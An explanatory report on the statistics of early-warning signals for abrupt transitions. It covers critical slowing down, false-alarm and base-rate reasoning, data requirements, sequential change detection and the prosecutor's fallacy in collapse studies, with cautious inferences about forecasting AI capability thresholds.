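# False alarms, hindsight selection and sparse data in warnings of approaching AI thresholds

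## How early-warning signals work and how they can be wrong

An early-warning signal is a measurable change that appears before an abrupt transition, early enough for someone to act on it. Ecologists and climate scientists developed many of these signals for systems such as lakes that turn from clear to murky, fisheries that collapse and ocean currents that may shut down. These systems can look much the same for decades, then shift quickly in ways that are hard to reverse.

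A similar warning would be useful for artificial intelligence. A developer or government may see a sign that AI is nearing a threshold, such as odd behaviour in a training run or a change in the trend of test scores, and must then decide whether to believe it. Acting on a false alarm may halt useful work needlessly and make people less likely to listen next time, but ignoring a correct warning loses time to prepare.

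In this debate, "threshold" can mean either a point past which a system's behaviour changes abruptly, or a level of AI capability or speed of progress that a developer has named in advance as dangerous. The mathematical theory of early warning deals only with abrupt change.

### Why a system slows down before it shifts

A system is in a stable state if it returns there after a small push. Global Tipping Points (2023), a report on abrupt change in nature and society, pictures this as a ball resting in a bowl. In a steep bowl, the ball rolls back quickly. As outside conditions change, the bowl flattens and the ball takes longer to return from the same push. Researchers call this critical slowing down. At the threshold, the bowl disappears and the ball rolls away to another resting place.

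Close to the resting point, a simple equation describes the motion:

dx = −λx dt + σ dW

Here x is the distance from the resting point, λ is the recovery rate, σ is the strength of the random shocks, and dW is the shock that arrives in the short time dt. The first term pulls the system back toward the resting point, more strongly the further away it is, and the second adds the random shocks. Without further shocks, a disturbance shrinks to about 37% of its original size after a time 1/λ.

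Two measurable quantities depend on λ. The variance, which measures how widely x swings, settles where the shocks add as much spread as the pull removes. The shocks add σ² per unit of time and the pull removes 2λ times the variance, so the balance is at σ²/(2λ). The autocorrelation measures how closely the system's position resembles its position a time Δt earlier, and it equals exp(−λΔt). Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals*, give both formulas in a slightly more general form. With σ and Δt both set to 1, they produce these values:

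| Recovery rate λ | Recovery time 1/λ | Variance | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50 | 0.99 |

As λ falls towards zero, the variance grows without limit and the autocorrelation approaches 1. (A real system leaves the simple equation behind before then, because its swings become too large for it.)

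Variance can also give a false warning, because its formula contains σ. If the shocks double in strength, the variance quadruples even though λ has not changed. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, think that many ecological monitoring programmes face this problem, because the climate is becoming more variable. The autocorrelation formula does not contain σ, which is a good reason to look at both measures. But as *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) points out, both can rise in a system with no threshold if successive shocks resemble one another and their statistics change over time.

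Another difficulty is that much of the signal arrives late. Clarke and colleagues use a small model in which the state Φ changes at the rate Φ − Φ³/3 − μ, where μ stands for the outside conditions. The stable state exists at μ = 0 and vanishes at μ = 2/3. In this model, λ falls from 2 at the start to 1.35 at the halfway point and 0.56 when μ has covered nine tenths of the distance. The variance is therefore only about 1.5 times its starting value at halfway, but 3.6 times at nine tenths.

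The theory also needs several things to be true at once. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, list four conditions:

- The system drifts slowly through a point where its stable state loses stability.
- The shocks are small and simple.
- The data are plentiful, accurate and frequent enough.
- The outside conditions change slowly and keep moving in the same direction.

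They add that it is often unclear how to check whether a given system meets these conditions. When it does not, the signal can miss a shift or give a false alarm. A system may shift without slowing first, either because conditions changed faster than it could follow or because of a chance transition. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated such chance transitions in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*. The requirement that the system respond quickly enough is a severe restriction on its own. In the model of Clarke and colleagues, signals computed from a record over time had skill only if the system responded roughly ten times faster than the conditions changed, even with the best choice of settings.

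Slowing can also precede changes that are smooth and reversible rather than abrupt, as Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025) note in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*. In some models, the pull back to the resting point strengthens as the range of recoverable states shrinks, and variance and autocorrelation fall before the shift. An analyst who looks only for rising indicators would miss such a shift.

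### From a record to an alarm

Analysts rarely know λ, so they look for signs of it in measurements over time. In *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) demonstrate the usual procedure on a simulated stock of grazed biomass. The grazing rate rose slowly over 1,000 time steps, and the stock collapsed at around step 970.

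They first kept only the data from before the collapse and removed the slow trend by subtracting a smoothed version of the series. Without this step, neighbouring values in a drifting series would resemble each other whatever the value of λ. But if the smoothed version follows the data too closely, subtracting it also removes the fluctuations that carry the signal.

Next they slid a window of 485 points, half the record, along what remained, one step at a time. At each position they computed the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) and the lag-1 autocorrelation, which measures how closely each measurement resembles the one before it, on a scale from −1 to 1. Short windows give noisy estimates, while long ones leave little of the record over which to see a change. This trade-off is separate from how many data points the method needs in total.

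The result is a new series for each indicator, and Kendall's tau measures how steadily it rises. Tau is the number of pairs of windows in which the later value is higher, minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the total number of pairs. A tau of 1 means that the indicator never fell, 0 means no overall direction and −1 means that it never rose. Dakos and colleagues obtained 0.944 for the autocorrelation, so the later value was higher in about 97% of pairs. Tau ignores the size of the rise, so a tiny increase scores as high as a huge one if it is equally steady.

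A high tau can also arise by chance more easily than one might expect. Neighbouring windows share all but one of their measurements, so the indicator changes smoothly and often drifts up or down by chance. To allow for this, Dakos and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial series with similar short-term correlations and no approaching threshold, and compared their taus with that of the original series. The rise in autocorrelation had a probability of 0.001 or less of arising by chance. For the rise in standard deviation, the probability was 0.073, above the common cut-off of 0.05. Standard deviation is one of the two main indicators, and its result was borderline even in a clean simulation with hundreds of points and a known threshold.

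Analysts are supposed to repeat the analysis with other window lengths and degrees of smoothing. Dakos and colleagues did so, with windows from 25% to 75% of the record. But someone could try many settings and report only the most alarming result, so Rietkerk and colleagues want the choices limited and based on independent information.

The procedure assumes that the record is stationary, or nearly so, within each window: the mean, spread and correlations of its measurements stay the same. The analyst then attributes any difference between early and late windows to a change in λ, but a change of instrument can produce the same difference. Sea temperature records, for instance, moved from water hauled up in buckets to more accurate buoys, and such a switch can change a record's statistics even when the sea has not changed.

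### How often an alarm is right

Turning an indicator into an alarm requires choosing a cut-off, such as a tau above 0.5, and any cut-off will produce some mistakes. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of cases with no approaching threshold that trigger a warning. The detection rate, d, is the share of real approaches to a threshold that trigger one. Lowering the cut-off raises both rates. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) plots one rate against the other to show this trade-off, which gets worse the more similar the indicator's values are in stable systems and in those nearing a threshold.

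Simulations can measure both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. For each setting, Clarke and colleagues measured the detection rate on 5,000 indicator series generated from runs in which μ moved towards its critical value. They measured the false-alarm rate on control runs in which μ was held still. These controls are negative cases, in which the transition never happens, and a collection of famous collapses has no such cases. Du Plessis and colleagues explain that such a collection can show how often a warning came before a transition, but provides little information about how often the same warning appears when no transition follows.

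Even good values of d and f do not answer the decision-maker's question, which is how likely it is that a threshold is near, given that the alarm has gone off. For that one also needs the base rate, b: how often a threshold is in fact near, before anyone considers the warning. Out of all cases, a share db are near a threshold and trigger the alarm, and a share f(1 − b) are not near one and trigger it anyway. The chance that an alarm is right is therefore

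db / (db + f(1 − b))

Suppose an alarm catches 80% of real approaches to a threshold and goes off in 10% of other cases. If thresholds are near in 5% of cases, then 50 out of 1,000 cases are real, and the alarm goes off in 40 of them. It also goes off in 95 of the other 950, so only 40 of the 135 alarms are right, or about 30%. For the same alarm, that figure would be 7% with a base rate of 1% and 89% with a base rate of 50%. *Time-series-analysis-based detection of critical transitions in real-world non-autonomous systems* (2024) similarly cautions that standard scores for a detection method can make it look better than it is when transitions are rare.

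Rietkerk and colleagues compare the confusion to that over a car alarm. A burglary will very probably set off the alarm, but when it sounds, a passing truck is the more likely cause. They also give an example using a simplified model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, a large system of ocean currents. Experts start with a one-in-three chance that a tipping point is approaching, and the data then show a tau of 0.3, which is statistically significant by the usual test. In the model, that value was about five times as likely with no tipping point ahead as with one. Applying the same rule as above lowers the probability to 8.7%, so the "significant" warning should have made the experts less worried. The inputs were chosen arbitrarily, so the figure is not an estimate for the real Atlantic, but the example shows that testing a signal against random noise is a poor substitute for comparing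 it with realistic alternatives.

All of these rates need a time limit, because "near" could mean next month or next century. Du Plessis and colleagues argue that a prediction of tipping at some unspecified future time can't be tested. They define the lead time as the time between the warning and the event. A correct alarm can still come too late to be useful if the lead time is too short to reach a decision and put it into effect.

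How sure one must be before acting on a warning depends on the downsides of acting. If a precaution has none, there is no reason to wait for a warning. If it has large downsides, a 30% chance that the warning is real justifies it roughly when those downsides are less than 30% of the harm it would prevent in a real case, so a government could reasonably act on an alarm that is probably false.

### Three kinds of AI threshold

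An AI "threshold" can mean the sudden appearance of a skill, faster progress across successive models, or a danger level defined by a company. Only the first resembles the systems that the theory of critical slowing down was developed to explain.

Such a skill can appear during a single training run. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) describes training as a system that moves step by step. Each step adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to reduce its errors, and the random choice of training examples supplies the noise. Some changes during training are abrupt. In grokking, a network that has already memorised its training examples suddenly starts to get unseen ones right. Language models also abruptly form induction heads, components that continue a pattern from earlier in a text. Farid acknowledges that the comparison has limits. The data and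 the size of the steps can change during training, so the record is not stationary in general.

Researchers also disagree about what kind of transition grokking is. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) interprets it as a loss of stability, in which the weights settle onto a narrow path, the path becomes unstable and the weights move to a new regime. This is close to the classical picture, so some slowing beforehand would be plausible. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) instead attributes it to random noise carrying a trapped network over a barrier. On that account, the logarithm of the waiting time grows in proportion to the batch size (the number of examples used per step) divided by the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Such an escape need not show any slowing beforehand,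 as Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes explain for noise-driven transitions in general. Whether there is anything to detect may therefore depend on which account is right, and the answer could differ from one task to another.

A skill can also be missing in one model and present in a larger one. Model size then corresponds to the slowly changing condition, but the comparison is looser because developers usually train each size separately, so there is no single system whose fluctuations researchers could track before the jump.

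The resemblance mostly disappears for a speed-up across successive models. Each release may differ from the last in its data, hardware and training methods, and progress has no obvious resting state to return to after a shock, so λ has no clear counterpart. Analysts usually fit trend lines instead and calculate the slope ratio, which is the rate of progress after a chosen date or model divided by the rate before it.

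People choose where to set a company's danger level, for example at the point where a model could give serious help to someone building a biological weapon. Nothing in the model has to change abruptly there, so there is no reason to expect critical slowing down. The usual test is again a trend line, drawn through scores on relevant tasks and extended to see when it will cross the level. The base-rate formula contains no λ, so it applies here as it does to a lake. Anyone who raises an alarm from a trend line still needs to know how often the same method produces an alarm when no threshold is near.

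## How much data a warning needs

Suppose a developer has released eight generations of a model, and someone wants to know whether the next will cross a threshold past which behaviour changes abruptly. Even if progress across releases had a recovery rate, and each generation gave one clean measurement of the system, eight measurements would be far too few to show the recovery slowing down.

### Eight measurements

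Let φ be the true lag-1 autocorrelation and n the number of measurements. An estimate of φ has a standard error of about

√((1 − φ²)/n)

which means that roughly two estimates in three land within that distance of the true value. With φ = 0.5 and n = 8, the standard error is 0.31, so estimates of 0.2 and 0.8 would both be unremarkable. Yet an autocorrelation of 0.2 implies a recovery rate seven times as high as 0.8 does.

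The variance is even harder to estimate. Its standard error, as a share of its true value, is about √(2(1 + φ²)/(n(1 − φ²))), or 65% in this example. Measurements that resemble their neighbours partly repeat the same information, so for estimating the variance, the eight provide only about as much information as five independent ones at φ = 0.5, and less than one at φ = 0.9. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) point out in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* that as critical slowing down strengthens the signal, each window holds fewer independent points with which to measure it.

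These formulas are accurate for long records but too optimistic for short ones. *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes* (Sørbye, Nicolau and Rue, 2020) reports that the common estimates of autocorrelation are severely biased when a record has fewer than 50 points. A standard approximation of the bias is −(1 + 3φ)/n. If the true autocorrelation is 0.5, the bias for the eight generations is −0.31, so the average estimate would be about 0.19, although the approximation is rough for a record this short.

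Correcting the bias doesn't make the estimate reliable. In simulations with 15 points, Sørbye and colleagues removed nearly all of the average bias, but the corrected estimates varied more and the typical error rose from 0.26 to 0.29. At that length, their correction also turns any estimate much above 0.5 into a value close to 1, the value expected at the threshold. Their software requires at least ten points.

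Detecting a change takes far more data than estimating a single value. Suppose an analyst compares an early window with a later, separate one, each holding n measurements, and raises an alarm if the autocorrelation has risen enough. For a false-alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 80%, the true rise must be about 2.49 times the standard error of the difference. Solving for n gives

n ≈ 6.18 × [(1 − φ₁²) + (1 − φ₂²)] / (φ₂ − φ₁)²

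where φ₁ is the early value and φ₂ the later one. A rise from 0.5 to 0.7 needs about 195 measurements in each window, or 390 altogether.

| Rise in autocorrelation | Fall in recovery rate | Measurements needed in each window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 26% | 860 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 49% | 195 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 68% | 77 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 85% | 37 |

The smaller data requirements apply only when the threshold is already close. In the model of Clarke and colleagues, the recovery rate does not halve until outside conditions have moved 71% of the way to the threshold. The analyst would then have to collect the later 195 measurements while conditions cover the remaining 29%.

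With eight generations split into two windows of four, the test detects the same rise roughly 10% of the time, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. If thresholds are near in 5% of cases, an alarm would raise the probability that one is near from 5% to only about 10%. Even this is an overestimate, because it ignores the bias.

### Five overlapping windows

The usual test, Kendall's tau on a sliding window, does no better. With eight measurements, a window of four has only five positions, and neighbouring windows share three of their four measurements.

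If the five indicator values were independent, all 120 ways of ordering them would be equally likely, and a perfect tau of 1 would arise by chance 0.8% of the time. But the windows overlap, and each step swaps the oldest measurement for a new one. If the indicator is the variance around a known mean, it rises whenever the new measurement is further from the mean than the one it replaces. In pure noise this happens half the time. The four steps compare four separate pairs of measurements, so the chance that all four go up is 1/16, or 6.25%. Even a perfect tau, the strongest warning this record can produce, therefore misses the usual 5% cut-off.

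Statisticians can adjust the test for overlap. Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu (2022), in *Practical guide to using Kendall's τ*, recommend a version that widens the range of taus expected by chance, based on how similar neighbouring values of the indicator are. It worked well in their simulations, including some with 120 measurements. But with five windows, the analyst would have to estimate that similarity from only four neighbouring pairs.

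Chen and colleagues also tested how scarce data affect tau. They simulated 400 records of a harvested population as the harvesting rate rose towards the level at which the population collapses, then thinned each record. With 2,000 or more observations, the taus tended towards positive values, as they should. With 200 or fewer, they were spread almost evenly around zero, much as for noise. The test was demanding because the harvesting rate stopped at 1.1 and the critical value was 2.6, but a useful early warning has to work at some distance from the threshold.

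A similar problem arose in a laboratory study, *Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic*. The researchers sampled their populations every three days, so a 30-day window contained only ten observations. With that window, the indicators often fell over time instead of rising as expected, and the researchers cautioned that these results might be unreliable.

### Slow conditions and fast recovery

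Collecting more measurements solves only part of the problem, because the method also treats each window as a stationary record even though the analyst suspects that the system is changing. This works only if the change is slow enough to be negligible within a window but large enough to show up between windows. Morr, Riechers and colleagues (2024) describe the same compromise in *Anticipating critical transitions in multidimensional systems driven by time- and state-dependent noise* and use windows of 1,000 to 5,000 points in their simulations.

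Morr and colleagues also show how a non-stationary record can hide a real approach to a threshold. In one simulation, the system moved towards its threshold while the random shocks weakened to less than a third of their original strength. Autocorrelation rose, as expected, but variance fell. An analyst who required both to rise would have missed the threshold. Morr and colleagues could resolve the conflict by estimating the strength of the shocks separately, but they had 1,000 data points in each window.

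Measuring more often shortens the window needed, but only up to a point. When φ is 0.5, successive measurements are about 0.7 recovery times apart, so a window of 195 measurements lasts about 135 recovery times. Measurements taken closer together would be more alike, so each would add less information. Even with perfect, continuous measurement, each window would have to last about 74 of the original recovery times to detect a halving of the recovery rate from the autocorrelation with the same error rates as before. The system therefore has to stay nearly unchanged for many recovery times, which is possible only if outside conditions change much more slowly than the system recovers.

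A simulation by Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen shows how little time this can leave. It was based on sea-temperature records, and conditions moved steadily to the threshold over about 140 years. With a 50-year window, or 600 monthly measurements, the rise in variance became detectable only about 60 years before the threshold. About 40 years later, the average wait for a chance transition had become shorter than the window, so the system could well shift before a full window of data had been collected. Detecting the rise in autocorrelation required even more data. When the rise in variance first became detectable, autocorrelation needed a window of about 75 years.

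*Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) used a much more detailed climate model and found signals up to 250 years before the circulation collapsed, but this came after about 550 years of monitoring.

Clarke and colleagues express the requirement as a single ratio, ε, which is the system's response time divided by the time over which outside conditions change. An ε of 0.1 is the tenfold difference in speed that a record over time needs if its signals are to have skill, meaning that they do better than chance. With a poorly chosen window, the limit could fall below 0.01. Assuming that the climate changes over about 50 years, they give crude estimates of ε for parts of the Earth system, including these:

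| System | Response time in years | Estimated ε |
|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 1,000–15,000 | 20–300 |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 15–300 | 0.3–6 |
| Boreal permafrost | 10–300 | 0.2–6 |
| Amazon rainforest | 50–200 | 1–4 |
| Convection in a polar ocean gyre | 5–50 | 0.1–1 |

Only the convection reaches 0.1, and only at the bottom of its range. So in this simple model, an observer would learn little from the usual signals about several of the systems people most want to monitor.

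Successive AI models probably fare worse, though this is an inference from the theory and nobody has measured ε for them. Developers build each generation differently, so no two measurements share the same conditions. A single training run is more promising because it has thousands of steps and researchers can hold many of its settings fixed.

Forecasting also depends on steady change. Near the most common kind of threshold, the square of the recovery rate falls in a straight line if outside conditions change at a constant speed, so an analyst can extend the line to estimate when it will reach zero. Du Plessis and colleagues list several ways this can go wrong. The change in conditions may speed up or reverse, or a different part of the system may become the slowest to recover. The system may also still be too far from the threshold for the straight line to apply. For AI, a sudden increase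 in spending on computing power would bend the line.

### Warnings that come late

When conditions change quickly, the warning signal may appear only after the threshold has passed. *Predicting tipping points* (Lohmann, 2026) demonstrates this with one of the simplest models of an abrupt transition. Conditions changed steadily over 15 units of time, and the stable state disappeared halfway through. The system stayed near where the stable state had been for a while, because the forces acting on it there were still weak. Across 10,000 simulated runs, autocorrelation approached 1 and variance rose sharply just before the system moved away, long after the stable state had disappeared.

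A real observer would see an even smaller rise, because Lohmann computed those values by comparing thousands of runs at the same moment, whereas an observer has one run and must average over time. With a sliding window two units long, the measured rise was much smaller, even when the underlying trend was known exactly. Estimating the trend and subtracting it reduced the rise further.

A warning may still help even if it comes too late for people to act before the threshold. Du Plessis and colleagues explain that a system can sometimes cross its threshold briefly and still return, if someone reverses the outside conditions quickly enough.

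A warning can also use a model of the system instead of a long record. In *Evaluating the skill of a geometric early warning for tipping*, Ritchie, Kachhara and Ashwin (2026) study systems under such rapid change that the usual signals fail or arrive too late. They calculate a moving boundary between states from which the system will shift and states from which it will not, and use the system's distance from that boundary as the warning. In a simple model of the Atlantic circulation, this method compared favourably with fixed cut-offs.

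The method needs no history, but it needs the system's equations, its present state and the future course of outside conditions. That future course can decide whether the system shifts. In one example by Ritchie and colleagues, the stable state vanished for a while and then came back. The system shifted if conditions changed slowly, but not if they changed fast enough that it was still near the stable state when that state returned. Nobody has the equations for AI progress, and future investment and research are part of what a forecaster is trying to predict.

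### Warnings hidden by other variation

A warning signal can also be present in a system but almost invisible in the data. In *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026) study a system that can vary in many independent ways, only one of which is losing stability. An observer who doesn't know which one will usually measure a mixture of the unstable part and other variation that stays the same.

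In their model, the variance of the unstable part is inversely proportional to the square root of the remaining distance to the threshold. Suppose an analyst raises an alarm only after variance has risen by 50%. If the analyst measures the unstable part alone, this happens when conditions have covered 56% of the distance. If stable variation makes up 90% of the original variance, the unstable part must grow to six times its original variance. That happens only at 97% of the distance, when most of the lead time has gone.

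The absence of a signal is therefore poor evidence of safety, as Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen stress. The choice of measurement can even remove the signal. In another of their models, which includes inertia, the system's position shows critical slowing down before the threshold, but its speed does not, and the variance of its speed stays the same.

Picking the most prominent measurement doesn't solve this. In simulated plankton populations, Morr and colleagues found that a common method for reducing several measurements to one would have selected mainly the predators, which varied the most, even though the loss of stability was in the prey. Lohmann similarly notes that in several climate models, the strength of the Atlantic circulation itself gives no warning before the circulation collapses.

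The same could happen with a broad index of AI capability. If one skill were about to appear abruptly, its fluctuations might be a small part of an average over dozens of tasks. This too is an inference, since none of these models represents AI. It suggests that measuring the particular skill would be better than watching the average, but that requires knowing in advance which skill to measure.

### Many measurements at once

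If a long record is impossible, many simultaneous measurements might take its place. A satellite can measure thousands of patches of forest on the same day. If each patch behaves like a separate copy of the same system, the differences between patches show how strongly each one tends to return to its resting point.

Clarke and colleagues tested this with ten linked points arranged in a ring, each with the same threshold. When the points were unconnected, signals computed across them kept some skill up to an ε of about 1, ten times the limit for a record over time. These signals also gave fewer false alarms in runs where conditions moved away from the threshold.

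The advantage of measuring across space disappeared when the points were strongly connected. The correlation length is the distance over which fluctuations at one point resemble those at another. Once it was about as large as the whole system, no part of the system was effectively independent, so measuring across space gave no useful warning.

This follows from the model's equations. The average of all the points recovers at a rate proportional to λ. Differences between points recover faster because neighbours also pull each other back into line. The broadest differences recover at a rate proportional to λ + D, where D is the strength of the connection. If λ falls from 2 to 0.2, the average recovers ten times more slowly. But with D = 80, which makes the correlation length about equal to the size of the system, λ + D falls only from 82 to 80.2, or about 2%, so an analyst comparing points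 would see almost no change.

A forest may therefore suit this method better than an ocean current, which moves more as a single unit. Clarke and colleagues found that neither method worked when conditions changed very quickly and the connections were strong.

AI developers can also take many measurements at once, by testing one model on hundreds of tasks or comparing dozens of models released in the same year. Again, we can only infer whether these measurements could replace a long record. The models share much of their training data and many of their methods, and often use the same kind of hardware. A better training technique can raise many scores at once. Developers also copy one another, which resembles the pull between neighbouring points.

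When measurements share causes of error, many of them can be only as informative as a few independent ones. By a standard formula, if the errors of m measurements all have correlation r with each other, their average is as precise as that of m/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent measurements. At r = 0.1, 100 models give about the same precision as nine independent ones, and at r = 0.5, about the same as two. Adding more models hardly helps, since the equivalent number of independent models can never exceed 1/r.

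Averaging over tasks could also hide a signal in the way that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen describe. The points in the ring were copies of one another, all approaching the same threshold at the same time, but arithmetic and translation are different skills and may change abruptly at different times or not at all. The closest match to the successful case would be many copies of one model, trained with identical settings and different random choices. Researchers can afford that for small models, but for the largest ones it would multiply an already enormous cost.

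### Speed against false alarms

So far the analyst has looked at a finished record, but a real warning system repeats the test whenever a new measurement arrives. Each test is another chance of a false alarm. Eight independent tests, each with a false-alarm rate of 5%, have a 34% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The analyst can require stronger evidence for each test, but will then take longer to detect a real change.

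Sequential change detection is the branch of statistics that studies this trade-off. It applies to any change in a series of measurements, including a speed-up in progress, and doesn't depend on critical slowing down. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a simple method that keeps a running total of the evidence. Suppose measurements normally vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the worrying change would raise their average to 1. After each measurement, the analyst adds its value to the total and subtracts 0.5. If the total falls below zero, the analyst resets it to zero. If it passes a chosen limit, the analyst raises the alarm.

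Suppose an alarm sounds when a running total passes a limit of 2.84. Each measurement, minus 0.5, is added to the total, which can't fall below zero. Measurements of 0.2, 1.1, 1.4, 0.7, 1.6 and 0.9 give totals of 0, 0.6, 1.5, 1.7, 2.8 and 3.2, so the alarm sounds at the sixth measurement. A limit of 1.6 would have triggered it at the fourth, but would also have produced more false alarms in quiet periods.

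A standard approximation gives the average delay between a change and the alarm:

| Average number of measurements between false alarms | Delay if the average rises by 1 standard deviation | Delay if it rises by half a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 6 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 10.5 | 31 |

Making false alarms ten times rarer delays a warning by only a few measurements when the change is large, but by many more when it is small. In 1971 Gary Lorden proved that this extra delay is unavoidable. When false alarms are rare, no method can make the worst-case average delay much shorter than the logarithm of the average gap between false alarms, divided by the average evidence from each new measurement. Page's method comes close to that limit.

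With one measurement per model generation, a rule that gives a false alarm once in 100 generations would take about six generations to detect a large change. In a record of eight generations, the change would have to begin by the third for the alarm to sound, on average, before the record ended. Accepting a false alarm every ten generations cuts the delay to two or three generations. Both delays assume that the analyst already knows the normal average and spread, but in practice the analyst would have to estimate these from the same few generations.

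*Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) applies the sequential approach to abrupt transitions. As outside conditions change in steps, the method takes 100 measurements at each step and computes their variance. Starting at the eighth step, it checks whether the variance is rising along the accelerating curve expected near a threshold or in a straight line. To avoid alarms from isolated odd results, the curve must fit clearly better three times in a row. The earliest possible alarm therefore comes at the tenth step, after 1,000 measurements.

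The method gave a warning in all 100 simulated approaches to a threshold. In the run that Masuda describes in detail, the warning came when conditions had covered 88% of the distance to the threshold. Some warnings came sooner, but the earliest ones placed the threshold much closer than it was.

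## Simulated systems that were never approaching a threshold

In a simulation, the researcher sets the outside conditions and so knows whether the system was approaching a threshold, a point past which its behaviour changes abruptly. Nobody can be certain of this for a historical collapse. In 2012 the ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings published two studies that used simulations for this reason. In one, they examined what happens when analysts test a warning signal only on systems known to have collapsed. In the other, they measured how often the usual signals fail even when the theory's assumptions hold.

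### The prosecutor's fallacy

The first study takes its name from a courtroom error. In 1964, witnesses to a robbery in Los Angeles described a blonde woman with a ponytail, who left in a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and moustache. Police arrested a couple who fitted the description, Janet and Malcolm Collins. The prosecutor multiplied guessed frequencies for each feature and told the jury that a random couple had a 1 in 12 million chance of matching. The jury convicted them, but the Supreme Court of California overturned Malcolm Collins's conviction in *People v. Collins* (1968).

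The guesses had no evidence behind them, but the argument would have failed even with sound figures. It gave the chance that an innocent couple would match the description, and the jury needed the chance that a matching couple was innocent. Bayes' theorem, the rule behind the earlier formula for alarms, connects the two:

P(innocent | match) = P(match | innocent) × P(innocent) / P(match)

Suppose any of 12 million couples could have committed the robbery. One of them did, and about one other would match by chance. If the jury knows only that a couple matches, the chance that the couple is guilty is therefore about one half.

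Boettiger and Hastings argue that research on past collapses is prone to the same mistake. An analyst picks a lake or a climate shift because the change was abrupt, finds that variance rose beforehand, and treats this as evidence that the signal works. Analysts can estimate only the detection rate from such cases, but a forecaster needs to know how likely an alarm is to be right.

Choosing collapsed systems also introduces a bias. Some may have collapsed in a chance transition, in which a rare run of random shocks makes a system collapse while outside conditions stay the same. In the notebook entry *prosecutors fallacy*, Boettiger (2012) traces the study to a remark he had made to his doctoral adviser that well-known climate examples might be chance transitions, and that selecting them might have made them look like successful warnings.

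### 266 chance collapses

To test this idea, the two ecologists simulated a population that gains and loses individuals at random. The average rates depend on its current size, n. With the settings in Boettiger (2012), *finer sampling in prosecutor's fallacy*, they are:

births per unit of time = 500n² / (n² + 200²)

deaths per unit of time = 0.5n + 180

The population is stable at about 504 individuals, where births and deaths balance. They also balance at about 250, but below that size deaths outnumber births and the population tends to die out. Outside pressure on the population, such as a toxic environment, is set at 180. The stable state would disappear if the pressure reached about 202, so a slow rise towards that value would be a real approach to a threshold, but Boettiger and Hastings held the pressure constant throughout.

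Even so, 266 populations collapsed by chance. (The preprint gives the number of runs as both 20,000 and 1,000. The larger figure fits the model much better: by the standard formula for such escapes, a population with these settings collapses about once in 320,000 units of time, so runs of 5,000 units should produce about 300 collapses in 20,000 runs, but only about 16 in 1,000.)

For each collapse, the researchers kept only the stretch of data leading up to it, excluding the collapse itself, as an analyst would with a historical case. They then calculated Kendall's tau for variance and autocorrelation in the usual way, and did the same for runs they had not selected for collapsing. High taus were more common before the chance collapses, so any given cut-off would have produced more false alarms there than in the unselected runs. The effect was strongest for variance.

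The bias depends on how often one measures. *prosecutor's fallacy initial look* (2012) describes an early attempt by Boettiger in which 129 of 1,000 runs collapsed, but the taus from collapsed and surviving runs looked the same. The final fall took less time than the interval between his measurements, so the data barely recorded it. The difference appeared when he sampled more often.

### Why a rare excursion looks like slowing down

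A system near its resting point takes steps in both directions. It can travel far from that point by chance only if a run of shocks mostly pushes it the same way, because the pull back gets stronger with distance. Such a run raises both indicators even though the recovery rate hasn't changed. Autocorrelation rises because each measurement closely resembles the one before it, and variance rises because the system moves further from its average than usual.

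These excursions are rare but fast. In the simple equation from the start of the report, dx = −λx dt + σ dW, the most likely path outward is an ordinary recovery played backwards. An analyst who saw only the outward part would conclude that the system was pushing itself away from its resting point, as if λ had become negative. The table gives the average wait for an excursion in one direction and the approximate duration of its final climb, which starts one standard deviation from the resting point. Both are in recovery times (1/λ).

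| Size of excursion in standard deviations | Average wait | Final climb |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 87 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 141,000 | 1.6 |

The wait grows very rapidly, while the move to the brink hardly gets longer. In the population model, the most likely fall from just below normal size to the brink takes roughly 13 units of time, after an average wait of about 320,000.

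Where the analyst cuts the record matters so much because the chance of a collapse in this model depends only on the current size of the population, not on its earlier history. If the record ends while the population is near 504, no statistic calculated from it can distinguish a run that is about to collapse from one that will survive for another 100,000 units. The apparent warning comes entirely from data recorded during the fall.

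### Whether the alarms were right after all

These alarms were false even though the populations did collapse. Rising variance and autocorrelation are supposed to show that a system is losing stability, but these systems were as stable just before the excursion as they had ever been. An official who believed the alarm would look for a worsening outside pressure to reverse, and there was none. The alarms' apparent success is also a result of selecting only populations that collapsed, because someone watching every population would see similar patterns in many that recovered.

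In a comment published in 2013, John Drake drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same result. Boettiger and Hastings describe him as arguing that the bias might make it possible to forecast chance transitions, which researchers had thought were unpredictable. In their reply, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2013), they said this was too optimistic because the pattern accompanies any large excursion, whether or not a collapse follows.

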